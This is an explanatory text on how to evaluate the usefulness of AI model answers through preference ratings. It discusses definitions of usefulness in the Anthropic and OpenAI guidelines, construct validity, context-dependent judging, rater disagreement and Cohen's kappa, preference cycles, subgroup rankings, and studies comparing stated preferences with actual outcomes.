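Anthropic's current definition, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It rejects both naive instruction-following and pleasing the user. Instead, the company's models should consider a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions, and long-term wellbeing. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content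 changed. The constitution gives no weights for these five considerations. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two conscientious raters could apply the constitution to the same pair of answers and choose differently.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is more concrete because it labels sample answers as acceptable or not. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, OpenAI prefers that the model ask about tone and shared memories rather than write a generic card. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers that the model assume Rochester, New York, and say so, rather than ask which Rochester the user means. In general, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against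 the inconvenience of a question. OpenAI revises the document from time to time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, so the same answer to a question with a false premise might be rated differently under the old and new versions.

These definitions can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter telling the landlord that no rent will arrive until he withdraws the increase. One assistant writes that letter. The other warns that withholding rent could lead to eviction and offers a letter that disputes the increase while the tenant keeps paying. A rater who rewards following instructions would choose the first answer, and a rater who considers the tenant's best interests would probably choose the second. Under Anthropic's constitution, the ideal answer would probably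 voice the concern and then respect the tenant's decision. Neither assistant did both, so a rater applying the constitution would have to decide which omission is worse.

The definition of "useful" can also change the win rate. Suppose B responds to 100 of the 1,000 prompts with a question, while A guesses what the user wants and answers. B wins 50 of those comparisons and 490 of the other 900, for a win rate of 54%. If the company had told raters that a question doesn't count as an answer, B might have won only 10 of the 100, and its win rate would have been 50%. If it had told them to reward questions that would improve the eventual answer, B might have won 80, and its win rate would have been 57%.

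### Checking the measurement against the quality

Raters' choices may not follow even a precise definition of usefulness. Evidence that a score measures usefulness, known as construct validity, has to be indirect, because nobody can observe usefulness and compare it with the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes two checks from psychology, where personality can't be observed directly either. The convergent check is whether the score correlates with other measures of the same quality, and the discriminant check is whether it stays largely unrelated to measures of different qualities.

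As a convergent check, the company might compare the win rate with the share of users who say they would use each answer. Evidence that the answers benefit users would be stronger, but it is harder to get. As a discriminant check, the company might look at length. Suppose B's answer was longer in 700 of the 1,000 pairs, and B won 420 of those. A's answer was longer in the other 300, and B won 120 of those. B again has 540 wins, but the longer answer won 60% of the time regardless of which version wrote it, so B's 54% win rate could be due only to its writing longer answers more often.

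The raters may still have been right despite these counts, since a longer answer may contain more of what the tenant needs. The company could find out more by adding sentences with no useful content to some answers. If raters preferred the padded versions to the originals, length itself would be influencing their choices.

Agreement between two measures can mislead when they share a cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines this problem with scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on standard tests. Researchers often use latent factor models to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. But larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" this method finds may be little more than size. Another method predicts scores from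 models' sizes or from summaries of their other scores, but it ignores measurement error and can fit the quirks of particular tests.

Kearns combines the two in his structured capabilities model, in which size helps predict each ability and the abilities predict the scores with some error. This removed the dominant factor that seemed to stand for size, and fitted the data better for its complexity than the usual factor model. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the method that doesn't allow for measurement error. These tests had correct answers, and the company doesn't have dozens of separate measures of usefulness to analyse in this way. The same caution still applies to the company, because if human raters and an LLM judge both favour B, it could be that B is more useful or that both favour long answers.

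Many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. About 53% gave evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

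The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. The review mostly describes tests with answer keys, since 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match and only 13% used human ratings. Tests of usefulness start from a vaguer concept, so they are unlikely to be generally better validated.

When a concept has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues recommend stating what it excludes and, if it has several parts, measuring each one separately. Zhou and Shbita show why separate scores matter. They tested models on turning written descriptions into diagrams of a sequence of steps. LLM judges scored the diagrams on criteria including logic and completeness, and the combined score weighted every criterion equally. After the researchers changed the prompts, the logic score rose from 67.7 to 80.6 for one small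 model and from 58.9 to 73.9 for another, yet the combined score fell. Someone who needed correct logic above all would have considered this an improvement despite the lower combined score.

### Requests that omit what the answer depends on

Even a rater with a clear definition of usefulness doesn't know the circumstances of the tenant asking about the 15% increase. The tenant's question is an underspecified request, meaning that it omits facts about the user or the purpose that a good answer depends on. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure.

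To find out how common such requests are in tests, they took 3,580 queries from five collections used to compare models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o sorted each query into one or more types.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Summarise recent work on mRNAs | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who was the greatest philosopher of the 20th century? | 19% |
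| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

The 76% includes queries that can be judged fairly without more information. A good explanation of how antibiotics work could serve many readers, even though a biologist and a child would want different ones. A more relevant figure is 53%, the share of queries (1,881) that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all labelled as needing further context. These labels also came from models, which may treat details as necessary that a person would consider unimportant.

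For each of the 1,881 queries, a model then wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. Someone who wants a five-day itinerary for Switzerland, for instance, might have an economy, mid-range or luxury budget and might be travelling alone or with family. Some questions were about the user, such as age, expertise or location, and others were about the answer, such as length or format. Malaviya and colleagues kept only questions that all three models considered important, an average of 9.3 per query. They showed the material for 154 queries to 251 people, with three per query. Majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, so roughly a quarter of the facts supposedly missing from the queries may not have mattered much.

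### What happened when raters knew more

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models from 2024 in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the judges had any context. In the second, the models answered the bare query, but the judges read one set of follow-up questions and answers describing the user. In the third, the models also read this set before answering.

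Three people judged each pair of answers. The study covered 100 queries for each pair of models in each setting, or 2,700 ratings in total. Five LLM judges also compared answers to all 1,881 queries, and none judged its own answers. The table gives the percentage of majority verdicts for the first and second model in each pair, and the rest were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
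|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLMs | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLMs | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLMs | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

People favoured Gemini over GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, but favoured GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when everyone had it. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse the ranking of two models. The results support this conclusion, but they don't show that the raters without context had chosen wrongly and corrected themselves once they knew who was asking.

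The human results don't support that inference. Both the answers and the raters' information changed between those two settings. The middle setting isolates the effect on raters, because the models still answered the bare query. In that setting, people preferred Gemini by 51% to 41%, almost the same as before. Giving context to human raters alone didn't reverse the order of any of the three pairs, but it did reduce Claude's lead over Llama from 21 percentage points to 9, mostly because ties became more common.

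The samples were also small. The researchers excluded queries on which the three raters reached no majority, and the percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini correspond to 82, 93 and 91 queries in the three settings. Without context, Gemini won 40 and GPT-4o 33. If people had no overall preference between the two models, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. GPT-4o's lead of 48 to 30 in the last setting is harder to attribute to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 5% of the time. Samples this small could also miss a moderate effect of context on the raters.

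LLM judges provide much better evidence that context alone can change a verdict. Given a description of the user, they switched from preferring Gemini to preferring GPT-4o, and from Gemma to Jamba, although the models had answered the query without that description. They also moved from a near tie between Claude and Llama to a clear preference for Llama. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may have been stricter than people about checking an answer against every item in the description. This could explain why small differences mattered more to them, while people were more likely to call a tie when both answers fitted the user well.

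The context also changed the task, because human raters had to mark whether each answer satisfied each of the follow-up items before choosing. A rater who has just checked nine requirements may choose differently from one who only knows the user's circumstances. The checking could also partly explain why raters with context justified their choices less often by style and other surface features and more often by content.

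Context made human raters agree somewhat more. When they compared GPT-4o with Gemini, an average of 71% of their judgments matched the majority verdict without context, 75% when only the raters had context, and 76% when the models had it too. The increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models, Claude and Llama, and only when the models also had the context. This measure makes agreement look high, because three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or 63% if they also called a tie a third of the time. Much of the disagreement evidently had causes other than missing context.

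The most plausible reading of the human results is that the settings tested different abilities. Gemini was about as good as GPT-4o, or slightly better, at guessing what a user wanted, but GPT-4o made better use of the details when the models had them. Both results could be correct, and which one matters more to a company depends on how much detail its users give.

### Judging an answer to an unknown user

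The company could supply context, as Malaviya and colleagues did. If its assistant remembers earlier conversations, or its users write long prompts, it makes sense to give the details to both the models and the raters. If most users type a single line, the models should answer that line alone, and only the raters should see who wrote it. In that case, if the models were given nine extra facts, the test would measure how well they follow detailed instructions rather than how well they serve someone who types "rent going up 15% help".

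Someone also has to invent the missing facts or get them from real users. Malaviya and colleagues had a model choose one answer to each follow-up question to form a consistent description of the user, but this doesn't make each kind of user as common in the test as in real life. If half the tenants in the test had luxury budgets, the result would depend heavily on people the company rarely serves.

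The model could also ask the user for more detail before answering. An ordinary pairwise comparison is a poor test of this, because the rater sees a question next to a complete answer, and the question helps only in the next turn. In a fairer test, the evaluator would write down facts about the tenant in advance and reveal only those the model asks for. Raters would then compare the final answers and consider how much effort each model required from the user. A model that asked nine questions before drafting a short letter should lose some credit for the delay, even if the letter was excellent.

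An evaluator can also score one answer for several plausible users. In the terms of the formula for Δ, the worth of an answer a to a prompt x is

V(a; x) = Σ P(u | x) × v(a; x, u)

where the sum covers the possible users u, and P(u | x) is the probability that someone who sends this prompt is that kind of user. Suppose half of the tenants who ask about a 15% increase want to negotiate, 30% suspect that it is illegal, and 20% are thinking of moving. A rater might score possible responses out of 10 as follows, deducting one point for the inconvenience of a question.

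| Response | Wants to negotiate (50%) | Suspects it is illegal (30%) | May move (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter proposing a smaller rise | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| A short overview of all three options | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| A question, then an answer that fits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

A rater who imagined the most common tenant would score the letter 9 and the overview 6, but the overview has a slightly higher average across all the tenants. The letter would have the higher average, about 6.4, if 60% of the tenants wanted to negotiate, 25% suspected the increase was illegal and 15% might move. A company worried about the people it serves worst might still prefer the overview, because no tenant would find it nearly useless.

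Asking is better than both as long as it inconveniences the user by less than 3 points. Asking helps less with the Rochester query. If 90% of users mean New York, and a correct guess is worth 9 and a wrong one 1, guessing averages 8.2. Asking gets 9 minus the inconvenience, so even a one-point inconvenience makes it slightly worse than guessing. This is consistent with OpenAI's preference for guessing in that case.

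Malaviya and colleagues used a version of this method to find out which people a model's default answers suit best. GPT-4o answered queries without information about the user, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its relevance to different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit young and middle-aged adults, people with middle or high incomes, and people from Western cultures better than they suited other people. The evidence is limited because Gemini's scores agreed only partly with human ratings of 75 of the queries, with rank correlations of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture, and 0.28 for income.

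If the pattern is real, it matters for OpenAI's instruction that a model should generally assume its users resemble "an average, reasonable human being". A model that treats a well-off Western adult as average could give the tenant sensible advice about hiring a lawyer, even though many tenants couldn't afford one. A rater with a similar background might miss the problem and count the answer as a win.

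Scoring across users is difficult because the company has to estimate what share of tenants is in each situation. Follow-up messages in its logs could help, since some tenants will write back that they have already decided to move or can't find their lease. But those messages would miss tenants who got a useless answer and left the conversation. Better estimates also wouldn't remove all disagreement, because two tenants with the same lease, income and plans may still want different letters.

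## Differences between users, and within one user over time

Suppose two raters compare two answers, a letter to the landlord and an explanation of notice periods, and choose differently. One may have clicked without reading. They may have different needs or tastes, so that different answers would suit them better. Or one may have no settled view and might choose the other answer tomorrow. The company records the same split vote in each case, but it should discard a careless vote, keep one that reflects a real difference, and treat one that could easily change as a sign that the answers are close.

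### Telling the causes apart

People can apparently change their judgments even when they are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers from 1 to 5. To check for carelessness, the researchers included some pairs of identical answers, which raters gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments and never less than 4. The researchers also showed some ordinary pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. Raters repeated their exact score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, although the average change was just a third of a point.

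Asking for reasons helps separate mistakes from real differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label sentence pairs, explain each label, and later judge whether the labels and explanations were valid. A rater who prefers a letter "because the tenant needs to reply this week" has a valid reason, but preferring it "because it states the legal limit" is a mistake if the letter doesn't state it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of items, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

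Experts also disagree with one another. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a fixed panel of experts to rate how human a chatbot's replies seemed, and the panel was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts differed over style, the user's mood or intention, and whether a reply should offer advice. One might consider a brief reply cold while another considered it respectful. Lin and colleagues therefore require their automatic judge to match the experts only where the experts agree, and to give a reasonable verdict elsewhere.

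Asking people the same question more than once can reveal unsettled opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in PRISM, a public collection of ratings that 1,500 people gave to chatbot answers in 2023. It found 44 cases in which a person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They had selected cases with large changes, so these numbers don't measure how common such changes are.

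Repeating questions can't show whether raters understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of them could answer consistently every time, so the company would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

Removing inconsistent raters can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone who scores every doubtful request 100 will look perfectly consistent, so filtering may favour people with extreme views over people who weigh each case.

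Differences between users and changes in one user's answers can share a cause, such as a close decision. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people changed their answers more often on difficult moral scenarios, and different people agreed less on the scenarios with unstable answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who never read the answers would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

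κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs as follows.

| | Rater 2 chooses B | Rater 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses B | 65 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chooses A | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, which is only slightly more than expected by chance. Each chooses B 80% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both choose B in 64% of pairs and both choose A in 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.06. If each had chosen B half the time and they had still agreed on 70 pairs, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.40.

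Careful raters can still have a low kappa. If B really is better in most pairs, both raters will usually choose it, and few pairs will show whether they also recognise a better answer from A. An evaluator should therefore report both raw agreement and kappa. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) does so for a group of LLM judges, whose raw agreement averaged 78% and whose kappa, in a version for several raters, averaged 0.39. Those figures imply that the judges would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance.

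In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas and gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. They chose opposite winners in 10% of cases, and in the other 46% one called a tie and the other picked a winner. So they disagreed mostly about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

### Twenty-five ratings of the same answer

Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item, too few to tell whether people are divided or one rating is an outlier. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, is better known for showing that different models give similar answers, but its ratings are unusually informative about disagreement between people.

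They started with 37,426 English queries from WildChat. Each was 15 to 200 characters long and opened a single-turn conversation with GPT-4. GPT-4o sorted the queries by whether they sought meaningful information and whether they allowed one valid answer or several. After rewording ambiguous queries, the researchers had 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones. They developed 6 main categories and 17 subcategories by hand from about 100 queries, and GPT-4o classified the rest. A query could have several labels. Creative content accounted for 58% of the open-ended queries, explanations of concepts for 23.6%, and brainstorming for 15.2%. The length limit and the rewording probably removed many of the messy requests that evaluators find hardest.

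For 50 of these queries, the researchers had 25 people score each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers. This gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across the options.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with automatic scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 LLM judges. The language models' scores reflected how predictable each answer was. All three kinds of score correlated much less with human ratings on answers that people rated about equally and on answers they disagreed about. The researchers suggest that developers train the scorers mostly on clear cases. Training a chatbot with such a scorer could push it towards one answer when people value several equally.

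Part of the fall would occur even if the scorers were just as accurate on these answers. If a scorer's errors are as large as the typical spread in quality between answers, its scores will correlate with quality at 0.71. With the same errors but half that spread in quality, the correlation would be only 0.45. Selecting answers that divide people has a similar effect, because if 25 people spread their scores evenly from 1 to 5, the average has to be close to 3.

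The results therefore show that a correlation measured on a mixture of good and bad answers is a poor guide to how well a scorer can choose between two good ones, which the company needs it to do when comparing B with A. They don't show that automatic scorers are worse at judging contested answers.

### What people say they want and what they reward

The company could ask users what they want instead of inferring it from their choices. PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100, then wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models. These stated priorities can therefore be compared with their scores. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people.

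The researchers matched each quality in the survey with a text feature that a program could measure, such as safety with the number of caution phrases. People who considered a quality more important did not, on average, reward its feature noticeably more (a difference of 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08). But features that the survey never mentioned mattered a lot. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length and 2.14 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusal language.

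Counting caution phrases is a crude way to measure safety, so this doesn't mean that people misunderstand their own priorities. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, they found that people who prioritised a quality did favour models with a reputation for it, with a corresponding difference of 0.85 points. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A company deciding how long its answers should be would do better to ask users about length than about the importance of being informative.

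Knowing more about a person hardly improved predictions of their choices. A model trained on everybody's ratings put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, written feedback from the same person's other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model with no personal information added 1.11. Including demographic details and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points.

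Chen and colleagues estimate, however, that people differed in how much weight they gave to length, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven favors shorter answers. But participants had a median of only 6 conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at just 0.02. The correlation was almost as low in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount. The small gain of 0.13 points may therefore reflect too little data per person rather than a lack of differences in taste.

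Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that people's stated preferences didn't match their choices. Fifty people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI help them draft. They ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency didn't. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. The paper calls this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. People ranked effort almost as high as urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06), so they were mainly wrong about urgency.

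### The same person, days or years later

About two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned for a follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026). The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, but fewer than half chose to edit the description, and the edits were generally small.

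The participants also compared four models without knowing which was which. The original model was Llama 3.1 8B as released. The pooled model was the same Llama with further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the personalised model had also learned from the participant's own ratings. The prompted model received a description of the participant in its prompt, and for half the participants it was a larger Llama. People chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, the personalised model scored 5.8 points out of 100 above the original, and the pooled model 4.3. About three quarters of the personalised model's improvement thus required no knowledge of the individual, and some of the improvement reflected longer answers.

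*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise found that information about a user didn't reliably improve answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer drew on personal details. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the personalised answer 34.6% of the time and the other 49.3%.

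Ten of these participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be wrong by 10 points, and the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

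This result puts agreement between different people in perspective. If a person chooses their usual favourite with probability q each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 68% when q is 80%. Two people with identical tastes who were equally reliable would also agree only 68% of the time. OpenAI's contractors, who agreed with one another in 73% of comparisons, therefore need not have had different tastes at all, although their task was different.

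The company can use the same reasoning to find out how much its raters' tastes differ. If raters repeat their own choices 68% of the time and match other raters' choices 67% of the time, nearly all the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. If they match others only 58% of the time, people probably want different things. To distinguish these cases, the company needs some raters to judge the same comparison more than once, and most preference datasets have no such repeats.

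People's standards can also drift in one direction. Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters active for at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of stricter voters can't explain the trend. But during 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner didn't change.

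Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts made little difference to the trend. The log contains no prompt text, so people might still have asked harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also identifies voters by internet address, which several people may share. If standards did rise this fast, a company that compared A's approval rating from last year with B's from this year could mistake an improvement for a decline. Asking people to compare A and B side by side avoids most of this problem. A company that needs approval ratings can keep testing a few unchanged models and subtract the drift in their scores. This method reduced the average trend on Chatbot Arena from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

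### Two groups behind the 54%

B's win rate of 54% could mean that every user chooses B slightly more often than A. It could also mean that 70% of users choose B in 70% of cases, while the other 30% choose it in only one case in six:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.49 + 0.05 = 0.54

In the second case, replacing A with B is a clear gain for 70% of users and a serious loss for the other 30%. If the company offered both versions and everyone used the one that suited them, users would get the answer they preferred in 74% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/6).

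If 1,000 people each make one comparison, the company can't tell whether everyone has the same 54% chance of choosing B or there are two groups with different tastes. If 100 people each make ten comparisons, it can begin to tell. About 11 of the 100 will choose B three times or fewer if everyone has the same 54% chance, compared with about 29 if there are two groups. The second design collects the same number of judgments from fewer people, so it estimates the overall win rate less precisely if tastes differ.

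### Majority preferences that form a cycle

Differences between users can also make it impossible to put answers in order. Suppose three tenants each rank three answers: a letter, a legal explanation and a comparison of moving costs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | Letter | Legal explanation | Moving costs |
| Tenant 2 | Legal explanation | Moving costs | Letter |
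| Tenant 3 | Moving costs | Letter | Legal explanation |

Tenants 1 and 3 prefer the letter to the legal explanation. Tenants 1 and 2 prefer the legal explanation to the comparison of moving costs. But tenants 2 and 3 prefer the comparison of moving costs to the letter. Every answer loses to another by two votes to one, although each tenant's preferences are consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same utility and predict an even split in every comparison.

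Versions of an assistant can form a cycle in the same way. Most users could prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A company that tested each new version only against the previous one would then announce two improvements and end up with C, which most users like less than A.

Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends the calculation to larger sets by dividing them into separate groups of three. With 30 answers there are ten groups, and the chance that at least one contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 answers it is over 99%. These figures are too high for real users, who don't rank at random. Nearly everyone prefers a sensible answer to gibberish, for example.

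Evidence on whether real comparisons produce cycles is mixed. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But the "voters" were measures such as accuracy and speed, and the researchers searched many combinations for any cycle. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a clear winner, with GPT-4 beating every other selected model, even though the votes violated stricter conditions for a consistent ranking.

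When no model clearly wins, an evaluator can report a set of leading models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. The leading set contains the models with a probability above zero. In the tenants' case, each answer would have a probability of one third.

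### Averages, groups and individuals

A plain average suits a company that has to give everyone the same model. It also needs the least data, because one comparison from each of 1,000 randomly chosen users is enough to estimate the overall win rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the company can't tell from the average which users the change makes worse off.

Reporting groups separately can reveal such losses. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but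 fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Language can also matter. Khalaf and colleagues divided Chatbot Arena votes by the language of the prompt and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking on non-English prompts than on English ones, although Opus was stronger overall. With the votes pooled, their method put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they set it to prioritize the language group with the lowest win rate, it spread the weight over four models. This raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the groups that had done best.

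Group results need far more data than overall results. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B wins 54% of comparisons in one group and 50% in another, the company would need about 2,450 comparisons in each group. Petrova and colleagues had between 1,848 and 2,636 per group. Their raters called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner, so group results on that question would need even larger samples. If the company tested 22 groups in which B was no better than A, it should expect about one to show a significant difference by chance.

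The company also has to choose groups that matter. A tenant's age may be only weakly related to whether they want to negotiate or move, and demographic details didn't help predict individual choices in PRISM. Grouping users by what they are trying to do might be more useful, but the company would have to ask them.

Personal evaluation estimates what suits each user, so it doesn't require choosing groups. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo ratings, which change after every vote, and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail to predict what most users prefer. But the large gap between two analyses of the same votes suggests that many personal rankings were unreliable. Rankings based on a few votes per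 person would often disagree even if everyone had the same tastes.

Comparing only two versions is easier, but establishing one person's preference still takes many judgments. If a user chooses one version 70% of the time, the company needs about 47 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference isn't luck. Few people would make that many for a test. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes first checking whether raters' labels behave as if there were one shared truth or several stable individual ones, so that evaluators collect personal data only where it is likely to help.

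However, the company may not need to be certain about each person. Suppose it asked every user to compare the two versions three times, then gave them the version they chose more often. With the two groups behind the 54%, users would get the answer they preferred about 66% of the time, which is above 54% but short of the possible 74%. The gain would probably be much smaller in PRISM, because personal information improved predictions so little there.

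## Answers people prefer and answers that help them

Even if the company gave each user the version that user chose more often, it wouldn't know whether that version helped them. Suppose the tenant prefers B's letter to A's because it sounds firmer. The landlord may take offence and refuse to negotiate, even though A's politer letter would have brought the rent increase down from 15% to 8%.

The tenant can approve of a letter within a minute of reading it, but won't know whether it succeeded until the landlord replies, perhaps two weeks later. The company finds out only if the tenant reports back. A lasting benefit, such as being able to handle the next increase without help, might take a year to appear and would depend on much besides the letter. The company's 54% measures only approval, and it comes from raters who don't have to send the letter.

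A tenant also sends only one letter, so nobody sees what the other letter would have achieved. To compare them, an evaluator has to give the two letters to different but similar tenants, preferably at random.

### Choosing a plan and then following one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with their results. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of step-by-step plans. Half the questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required combining several facts. Each question had two plans, both written by the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen 2 72B or Llama 3 405B). The researchers instructed the models to make the two plans differ in strategy, detail and number of steps, and never to reveal the answer.

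Participants first read both plans and chose the one they thought would help them solve the question more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for maths, a search tool for trivia, and three minutes per question. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took, and collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan. About a third of the participants made no comparisons and did about as well as the rest, so comparing the plans first doesn't seem to have affected results.

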